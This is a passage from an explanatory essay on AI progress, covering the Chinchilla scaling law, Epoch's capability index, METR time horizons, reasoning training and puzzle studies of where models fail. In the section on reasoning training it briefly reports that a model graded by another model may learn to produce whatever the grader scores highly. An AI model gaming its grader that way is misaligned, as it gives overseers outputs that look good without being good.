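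$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure of the first word of a stranger's email. The term with *N* is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from having too little training text.

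Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected the fitted numbers. With their values, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a predicted loss of

$$1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.3658}} = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 \approx 1.974$$

which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about 14%. These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many weights and about a fifth as much text, and took roughly the same computation to train.

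| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Gopher's developers had devoted too much of their computation to model size. Under the formula, returns also diminish quickly, since halving the extra loss from limited text takes nearly seven times as much text.

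The numbers needed correcting because the published formula fitted the data badly. Besiroglu and colleagues showed this using 240 of the training runs, which they recovered from a published chart, partly by reading the color of each dot. The original team confirmed that the program searching for the best values had stopped too early. Rounding one exponent made the fit worse. The reported error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

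The mistake had limited practical effect. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per weight, but the team's two other methods pointed to about 20, and the team used that ratio for Chinchilla. The corrected fit also gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio hardly changes as budgets grow because the two exponents are nearly equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more text than that because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

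Predicting the loss itself is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs, tested it on runs with up to 50 times the computation, and found that the formula's predictions got worse as the difference in computation grew.

### What the loss leaves out

A developer who could accurately predict a model's loss still wouldn't know what the model will be able to do. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 collections of text in one comparison. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5%, over 7 points higher than Gopher. But the difference varied widely by subject. Chinchilla scored 70% in anatomy to Gopher's 56%, both scored 41% in machine learning, and Chinchilla scored 32% in college mathematics to Gopher's 37%.

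The fall in mathematics may be due to chance, since that part of the test has only about 100 questions. More importantly, guessing among four answers gives 25%, so neither model could do much college mathematics.

A small calculation shows how a large change in ability can hide in the loss. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 10% to giving them 90%. It has gone from mostly failing at sums to mostly getting them right, and its average loss has fallen by

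$$\frac{\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1}{1000} = \frac{2.197}{1000} \approx 0.002$$

A developer watching only the average loss could easily miss it. Conversely, the loss can fall because the model has become better at predicting something nobody needs, such as the boilerplate at the bottom of web pages.

### How developers train models to reason

A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to give the answer to a hard problem immediately, it has little computation to spend on it. Writing out steps gives it more, much as pencil and paper help a person with long multiplication. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained further to make good use of such steps, usually with some version of this procedure:

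1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer and writes several attempts at it, each with its own steps.
2. A verifier checks where each attempt ended up, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or by running a program against tests.
3. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed attempts less likely.
4. The cycle repeats with new problems.

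One common version of the training compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts get a push of +0.75 and the wrong ones a push of −0.25. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

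This resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-play, in that the model learns from its own attempts and an automatic check decides which were good. Both methods are limited by the need for such a check. Programs can easily check many tasks in mathematics and software, but no simple program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Developers can have another model grade such work, but the trained model may then learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even if it isn't good. Zvi Mowshowitz complains of this problem in OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

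### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks wear out quickly. A test on which every new model scores 98% can't show which is best, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on many of the tests that developers use now. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, links old and new tests by way of the models that took both. Its index assumes that each model *m* has a single capability $C_m$ and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty $d_b$ and a slope $a_b$, and predicts the score as

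$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - d_b)}}$$

Epoch fits all these numbers together. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 170 should score 98%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 122 |
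| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The scores for GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 come from Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, and GPT-6 Astra's comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or tests, so scores from different editions can differ by a few points. The refitting might explain part of the 8-point jump over two months this autumn.

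Reasoning training seems to have mattered a great deal. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. In a separate analysis, however, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before that release, and describes the two as only roughly coinciding.

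The index measures capability far better than generality. Because it compares models with each other, a weakness that all of them share doesn't lower any model's score. Epoch's scores for single fields have the same limitation. GPT-6 Astra has 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, a gap of less than six months at the current pace, but those scores only rank it against other models in each field and don't show whether a person would find either field easier. Epoch also warns that developers can tune their models to well-known tests.

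### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a yardstick with a human unit. Its staff pay skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time them. They then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve to its successes:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a four-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6 succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks, which are two doublings shorter than its horizon, and on 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would have to be limited to tasks of about 48 minutes or less.

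This is an agent characteristic curve with human working time as the measure of difficulty, and success falls gradually as tasks get longer. The model in the example fails at nearly a quarter of tasks that are one-fourth the length of its horizon, so something other than length must make the ones it fails hard for it.

Using a new version of its measure, METR (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at about three and a half hours. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. The tasks are too short to measure much longer horizons well. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to a METR (2026) progress report. METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but when a model succeeds at nearly all of them,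 a few very long tasks determine the estimate. Choices in the analysis also matter more now, and correcting one statistical mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do two days of anyone's job. The tasks come with clear instructions, a program can usually score the result, and nobody has to consult a colleague. In its original study of March 2025, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the work goes on and whether a single mistake can ruin it. The average task had about 3 of the 16 features, and none had more than 8. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length.

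But METR also found that models had been improving at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. That counts against the threshold view, which predicts progress on tidy problems and a plateau on messy ones. The evidence is limited, because even the messier tasks were tidy compared with ordinary office work, and the models in the study are now old.

### The case for a continuum

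In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers keep repeating one mistake. They build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while, until a simpler method that can use more computation outperforms those programs. The lesson is bitter because the researchers had hoped their understanding would matter. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation grows, and gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

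The progression from AlphaGo to MuZero fits the lesson very well, and recent robotics results fit it too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 39.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, claims that the model also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots and can do robot tasks it was never explicitly trained for. These are a company's claims about its own product. If they hold up, a general model has overtaken specialized ones at controlling robots, which the continuum view would predict and the separable view has the most trouble explaining.

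However, Sutton's lesson is about which methods work best, and those methods can still produce narrow systems. AlphaZero used search and learning, the methods he recommends, but its chess network couldn't play shogi. Sutton also doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson, because they learn from human-written text instead of their own experience.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, give the continuum view a mathematical form. They rely on a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both among the report's authors, which one can write as

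$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The sum runs over every task *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is how well the agent *π* does at the task, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple tasks count for more. On this scale, human-level intelligence is just a region that a system passes through. Nobody can calculate the score, because there is no general method for calculating *K*, and Genewein and colleagues use it only to give the idea a formal basis. Almost any average over a huge number of tasks will rise gradually, even if some of the abilities behind it arrive suddenly or not at all, so the smooth scale isn't evidence that the abilities themselves improve gradually.

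Their evidence about actual progress is more useful. They estimate that hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, that spending on it grows 2.5 times, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together that makes

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective" computation. The algorithmic part is easy to overlook in a discussion of scale. Alpha-beta pruning let chess programs search twice as deep on the same machine, and a good many small improvements to language models have had the same sort of effect. More of the search, in other words, goes where it is likely to pay.

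If Chinchilla's developers had used ten times the computation, split evenly between weights and text, the corrected formula predicts that the model's loss would have been 1.921 instead of 1.974. That difference looks tiny. The continuum view needs such small falls in loss, along with reasoning training, to keep producing large gains in ability. They have done so since 2020, but no theory guarantees that they will continue. Genewein and colleagues themselves allow that steady progress might require exponentially growing amounts of computation. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, assume that general capabilities won't jump suddenly when computation and research effort increase gradually, and that nothing fundamental will stop progress at the human level. They present both as planning assumptions and don't claim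 to have proved them.

The boldest version of the view appears in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, in which the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that current language models have general intelligence by any standard that individual people meet. Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they first remove requirements that no person satisfies, such as making no errors or mastering every field. They then set out three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The second level is expert achievement, such as gold medals in olympiads, and the highest is revolutionary discovery. The models have reached the lower two levels, and hardly any people reach the highest.

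They answer the usual objection that models invent facts by pointing out that people have false memories. Others object that models lack bodies, and they reply that Stephen Hawking did physics almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

The weak point is the inference from achievements to general ability, which Chollet warned about. A model trained on more mathematics than anyone could read in a lifetime may have reached olympiad standard in a different way from a teenager. Chen's group could reply that if a system has enough different achievements, it does not matter how it came by them. This reply gets stronger every year, but it would be stronger still if the models failed at the same things people do.

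### Uneven performance

Language models mostly don't improve evenly across tasks. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra in eleven valuable fields, from chip design to law, and found that it led overall but was bad at software engineering. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning general intelligence that is strong at some tasks and weak at others.

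The unevenness is clearest in tasks that resemble real jobs. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a June 2026 test in which models had to complete projects using thousands of scattered emails, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. It mostly missed details that it could have caught only by combining several sources.

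A figure like 3% makes the models look worse than they are. If a task has twenty criteria and a model meets each one 84% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all twenty with a probability of

$$0.84^{20} \approx 3\%$$

A client would probably be happy with much of that work after an hour of corrections. But she would first have to find the mistakes, which could take as long as doing the job.

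Older figures are even lower and less relevant. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that the best system completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to an acceptable standard. People still quote that number, but it describes systems from October 2025.

Results from 2026 have therefore changed this objection but not removed it. Critics used to collect simple blunders, such as miscounting the letters in a word, which newer models rarely make. (Failures on long puzzles are a separate matter.) The models' remaining difficulty with understanding what a colleague wants is harder to dismiss, because most people do this easily and it matters in almost every job. The models are still a bit like agent C in the earlier comparison, which solved very hard tasks of one kind and missed easy ones of another. However, they now cover far more than one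 in four kinds of task.

### Learning after training

A language model's weights stop changing when its training ends, so it doesn't keep improving with experience the way a new employee does. It can use any text in its context, including corrections, but doing so doesn't change its weights. Developers work around this by letting a model keep notes in files and read them at the start of the next session.

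Under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition, this is the most important objection. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Epoch reported that AI struggles to learn from experience. The result predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and may understate their abilities, so repeating the test would be useful. So far, the evidence from 2026 has done more to confirm this objection than to weaken it.

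Models can also learn from use more slowly. Developers can collect records of what went wrong, train the next version on them, and release it to everyone at once months later, as Waymo does with its cars. This works well for mistakes that many customers encounter, but it doesn't help a customer who has repeatedly explained an unusual rule specific to her accounts department.

### LeCun's and Marcus's predictions

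Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has long argued that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors compound. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere wrong, and the model can't recover, then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is right is $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for a thousand tokens and about one in 22,000 for ten thousand.

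Reasoning models have made this argument outdated. They write many thousands of tokens on a hard problem and often reach the right answer, because they can check a step, find the mistake and start again. Training that rewards correct final answers encourages them to do so.

His other main argument has held up better. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{14}$ bytes through her eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train the largest models, and he thinks text alone can't teach a system how the physical world behaves. Current models also train on images and video, so their results no longer test this claim directly. Fable 5.2's robotics results suggest that a model built mainly on language can get further with physical tasks than he expected, though its score of 64.9% with simulated arms is still far short of a child's ability to clear a table.

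The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 50 points since GPT-4 came out in 2023. If the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus meant that larger networks would soon stop improving when he wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", he was wrong. He has a better case if he meant that something would have to be added, as he had always said. Models without reasoning training have improved less than half as fast as the best models, so much of the recent progress came from adding verifiers and practice to plain prediction.

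He was also complaining about reliability, which has improved more slowly than the ability to do difficult tasks. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a test with real spreadsheets correctly in all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once in five attempts, so its answers still need checking.

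### A scored definition of AGI

Disputes about whether language models qualify as general intelligence often go unresolved because the two sides use different standards. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tries to settle the question by scoring models on ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for vision, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

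This is more informative than a yes or no, but the total depends heavily on adding the marks. A system could score 90 and still be unable to learn anything lasting. Multiplying the marks instead, on the theory that a mind needs all of these abilities at once, would make the total zero if any one mark were zero. People with severe amnesia are a hard case for both methods. They can still talk, reason and play cards, so it would be strange to deny that they have general intelligence, which supports Chen's group. But they can't hold most jobs, and the ability to do so is closer to what forecasters usually mean by AGI.

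GPT-5's total of 57 is out of date, since the model stands 24 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. Its zero for storing long-term memories is more interesting, because GPT-4 also scored zero, even though the index rose by 28 points and the overall mark more than doubled between the two models. The range of tasks that language models can do has shown no sign of levelling off below the human range. But two and a half years of extra computation, text and reasoning training made no measurable difference to their ability to retain what they learn, and supporters of the continuum view have to explain why.

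## Puzzles of adjustable size: where performance breaks down

Testers can't make an office task slightly harder for a language model without changing other things about it, because a longer assignment usually requires different knowledge too. Puzzles don't have this problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the rules stay the same.

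### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used puzzles of adjustable size to find out where reasoning models fail. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests because older questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of one American school competition than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better on the 2025 edition.

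| Puzzle | What the solver must do | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs to another peg | $2^n - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line with one gap, moving only forward | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | roughly proportional to *n* |
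| Blocks World | Restack *n* blocks into a given order, moving only the top ones | roughly proportional to *n* |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each had to write out its complete list of moves without tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator carried out the moves, and the attempt failed if any move was illegal. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times.

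On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often wrote down a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, every model's success rate dropped to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight discs, which need 127 and 255 moves. The reasoning models began to write less near the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

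Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This was perhaps the most surprising result, because following a method ought to be much easier than finding one. However, the method for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and probably appeared many times in the models' training data, so supplying it may have added little. The researchers answered this objection by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the method they supplied there tries each possible move in turn and backs up whenever it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to do the whole search.

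The solution length at which the models failed also varied widely between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, making its first mistake as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

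### Objections and repeats

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most embarrassing objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross safely in a boat for three, yet Apple's test marked models as failing them. Apple's researchers removed these sizes in a revised version, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onward anyway, including at sizes that can be solved.

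Lawsen also argued that the answers were too long. At about 10 tokens a move, the 4,095 moves for 12 discs take 40,950 tokens and the solution for 13 discs takes 81,910, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out the answer for 13. Apple dropped the sizes above 12 as well. But the collapse came at around eight discs, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen attributes this to the models stopping early on purpose, and one did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some short answers, but it can't explain wrong moves, and the models' lists for eight discs typically went wrong at around move 40 or 50.

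Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that prints the moves, instead of listing the moves. They did very well with 15 discs, a puzzle of 32,767 moves, and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who sets an integral to be done by hand isn't looking for the answer that software would give. This is fair, since reproducing a famous program is weak evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar puzzle. But writing out hundreds of moves isn't a good test of understanding either, because a person who understands the Tower of Hanoi perfectly would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and it would be more sensible for them to write the program.

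Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' claims on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out the output limit as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed at around eight discs. When they had two copies of the model take turns, the results got worse, and the pair often moved discs back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

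The results for River Crossing were quite different. Once the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes 197 crossings, but the method is simple because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair per trip. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which needs just 11 crossings, but very few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

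The collapse in the Tower of Hanoi and the unevenness between puzzles both remain after these corrections. The unevenness matters more for judging generality. Within one puzzle, the models behave like the calculator that fails only on very long numbers, but across puzzles they are more like the one that can multiply only even numbers. A model that can make 31 correct moves in one puzzle but not 11 in another is limited by something other than the number of moves.

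*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reported a larger version of the experiment, with nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and six models, among them GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy again dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. The models still had no tools, and any formatting error in an answer counted as a failure. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so these results don't show where Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would break down.

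Simple arithmetic shows that a model can really reason and still collapse abruptly as puzzles grow, so an abrupt collapse isn't necessarily a sign of pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues assume that it is, and that a model which really reasons would get worse gradually.

### A thousand moves without a mistake

LeCun's formula for compounding errors applies here, with moves in place of tokens. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, whatever happened on the moves before, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs and no mistakes is

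$$p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs requires $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect run is $0.999^{1023}$, or about 36%. At 99.99%, it is about 90%.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% accurate | 99.99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
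| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disc roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time therefore solves most eight-disc puzzles but almost no twelve-disc ones. On a chart this looks like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move is the same throughout.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy per move look large. A model that is 99% accurate on each move has an even chance of completing 69 moves without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 moves, and at 99.99%, 6,931. On a test of single moves, the last two levels of accuracy would be hard to tell apart.

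This assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every move, but Apple's data suggest they aren't. Claude got past move 100 in some ten-disc puzzles but went wrong before move 50 with twelve discs, although a constant error rate would make mistakes in the first 50 moves equally likely in both. Models normally pick each token partly at random, but this doesn't fully explain the mistakes. When the researchers switched the randomness off for R1, it still collapsed, at eight discs instead of nine.

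*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the assumption more directly. It gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, so that only the execution could fail. Accuracy still fell as the run went on, partly because models were more likely to make a mistake when their own earlier mistakes were in their context. Making the model larger did not fix this, but reasoning before each answer largely did. So for models that don't reason first, the independent-error formula overestimates accuracy on long runs.

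In longer and more varied work, the evidence at first seemed to favor a constant rate. The philosopher Toby Ord looked at the tasks behind METR's time horizons, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a fixed chance of failure for each minute a person would need fits the results well. Each system then has a half-life *h*, like a radioactive element, and succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability

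$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

A system with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

The formula puts the task length for 80% success at $h \log_2 1.25$, or $0.32h$, so the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. METR measured a ratio of four to six in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The larger ratio means that systems fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and less often on long ones.

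Ord has since changed his mind. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), he now thinks that the rate of failure probably falls as a task goes on. Researchers describe this with a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

where *s* sets the time scale. The rate of failure is constant if *κ* is 1 and falls over time if *κ* is smaller. Ratios of four and six correspond to values of about 0.82 and 0.63, and one 2026 analysis estimated values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

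A falling failure rate might mean that a system which has survived the first hour has understood the task and is now fairly unlikely to fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* explains that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose a system never fails at half of the tasks and has a one-hour half-life on the rest. It succeeds at 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. A quarter of runs fail in the first hour and only a sixth of the remaining runs fail in the second, even though the risk stays constant on each task. Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations.

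*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports the opposite trend for systems that make long series of business decisions, which fail at an increasing rate as the run continues. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a programmer's tests show when something has broken, so a system can repair it, whereas a model that writes out a list of moves gets no feedback until the end. Assuming that errors are independent is a reasonable first guess, but whether it overestimates or underestimates success depends on whether the system can notice its own mistakes.

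### A million moves by majority

If the chance of a mistake depends on how much a model has already written, one remedy is to have it write very little. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with 20 discs, which take 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and worked as follows:

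1. A fresh call to the model receives the solution strategy, the current position and the previous move, and nothing else.
2. It returns one move and the position that results.
3. The system throws away any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because such answers are wrong unusually often.
4. It repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning position goes to the next call.

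The voting does most of the work. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and the wrong votes all go to the same alternative (the worst case), then requiring a lead of *k* votes gives the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At 99.9% accuracy with one vote per move, the chance of getting through a million moves is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need a few more votes per move.

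The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The experiment also helps to explain Apple's results. When each call handled only one move, adding discs barely changed the error rate. A large stack therefore isn't harder for the model than a small one, as long as the model doesn't also have to keep track of hundreds of earlier moves. *LEAD* (2026), which uses two of Apple's puzzles, likewise argues that isolating each step keeps errors from building up through the context.

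Voting also requires errors to be mostly independent, since a mistake that every voter makes will win the vote. In a trial of 10,000 moves, two separate runs never made an error on the same move. Some moves were still unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers made shared errors rarer, but Meyerson and colleagues warn that in other tasks one unusually error-prone step could make the whole attempt fail.

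This result shows no clear gain in intelligence. The experiment did not change GPT-4.1 mini's weights or make it better at learning anything new. People supplied the strategy and chose the representation, having noticed that the current position and the last move are all one needs to choose the next move. In Chollet's terms, the skill came from their own knowledge, as Deep Blue's came from its engineers' knowledge. Even so, the system handled thousands of times as many steps as the models in Apple's test, which makes it about as pure an example of the separable view as one could find.

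MAKER's result also covers only one kind of complexity, the number of steps. Once the strategy is known, the Tower of Hanoi has one right move at every point, however long the puzzle gets. MAKER completed a million steps of this kind without an error. A supporter of the threshold view could say that finding the strategy requires intelligence and can't be done by any amount of voting.

Meyerson and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish insight from execution and say that they tested only execution. They also acknowledge that some important problems may not divide into small steps, or that finding the steps may take too much computation. In a preliminary experiment, they had models propose and vote on ways to divide the problem, with promising results on multiplying long numbers. Still, much valuable work is mostly execution. Hospitals and tax offices rely on checklists and second signatures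 because even intelligent people make mistakes in long routines. If cheap models can be made reliable with similar checks, the gain may be considerable even without a more intelligent model.

### A claimed proof that learning cannot get there

The experiments so far tested particular models, so a better model can always overturn their results. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a claim that doesn't depend on which model is tested. They say they have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like intelligence by machine learning, and conclude that any system built in the near future is at best a decoy.

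Their argument imagines an engineer in ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and she may use any learning method. She has to produce a program of limited size that behaves as a person might in new situations, though it only has to do so noticeably more often than random guessing would. The time she takes may grow with the length of the situations, but not explosively.

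According to the theorem, this problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The generous conditions seem to strengthen the result, since real engineers have messier data and aim to do much better than chance.

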